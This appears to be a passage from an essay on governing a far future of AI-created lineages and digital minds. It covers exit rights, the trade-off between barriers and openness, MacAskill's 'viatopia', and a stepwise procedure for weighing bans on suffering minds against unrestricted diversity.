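The best-known version of diversity with limits is Robert Nozick's in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He proposed a utopia made up of many communities, each formed by people who share an ideal. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) applies this idea to a world with advanced AI and treats the freedom to leave one community and join or found another as central. Because people could leave, communities would compete for members, and cruel communities would lose them.

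But a mind built to suffer can't simply leave, because its lineage controls the computer it runs on and the nearest refuge may be millions of light-years away. Ramsahoye mentions that a lineage could also design its inhabitants never to want to leave. A right of exit protects only those who can use it, so the framework also needs a minimum standard of treatment for those who can't.

Ramsahoye describes a future much like the ten-lineage world, where strong defences preserve good and bad societies indefinitely and stop either kind from spreading. In a section of the essay, Aaron Aggarwal calls the underlying difficulty the "symmetry problem". Barriers that protect a community from hostile outsiders also trap its members and shut out ideas that might improve it. Opening the barriers helps the members but makes it easier for one aggressive culture to take over everywhere.

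Ramsahoye would normally rely on voluntary cooperation, but allows targeted, non-violent intervention when a regime uses the rule of non-interference to trap and oppress its members. The essay also identifies two errors that such a framework must avoid: excluding good cultures, which corresponds to losing p, and including bad ones, which corresponds to failing to cut t. It leaves open whether defences can be selective enough to avoid both.

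MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) looks for limits that make sense before anyone knows what the ideal future is. He defines *viatopia* as an intermediate state of society "on track for a near-best future, whatever that might look like". It is like a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do with her life. His provisional conditions include very low catastrophic risk, the ability to coordinate and trade, institutions that help better arguments win, and keeping a wide variety of futures possible.

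He contrasts this with designing a perfect society in advance, which people in every generation have done badly, and with solving only the most urgent problem at any given time. We couldn't use the second approach to decide whether to speed up AI for medical cures or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

Keeping options open can favor a ban, because a ban is easier to reverse than the effects of having no ban. Lineages that forbid a kind of mind can lift the ban and build it if they later learn that it flourishes. But if they permit it and later learn that it suffers, they can't undo that suffering, and the lineage responsible may be beyond anyone's reach. The case for a strict ban is therefore stronger before the lineages separate, provided that they keep a way to relax it. A permanent ban based on today's understanding of minds would be much harder to defend.

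### A procedure for choosing

1. Elena should compare the three policies on each view she takes seriously before giving the views any weights. If one policy comes first on all of them, she can choose it without a common scale.
2. She should then estimate t for unrestricted lineages and how far a ban would reduce it. If inspectors couldn't recognise suffering or reach the domains, only unrestricted diversity and the singleton are left to compare.
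3. She should work out the ban's break-even k, which is the loss in p divided by the reduction in t. If every k she takes seriously is higher, the ban is better than unrestricted diversity on all her linear views. If some are lower, she should look for a narrower ban.
4. She should estimate the chance that someone misuses the enforcement system, and judge a singleton by the same standard. Even a chance of a few percent can make unrestricted diversity better if k is low.
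5. She should ask whether ambitious lineages will buy most of distant space and whether lineages are likely to fail together. If that space will be sold, a linear view favours more lineages only if k is below p/t. Linked failures count against diversity if she mainly fears one enormous disaster.
6. If her views still favour different policies, she should try at least two scales and an imagined parliament. If the ranking changes with the scale, she should look for a compromise that every delegate would accept, and delay any settlement that nobody could later reverse.
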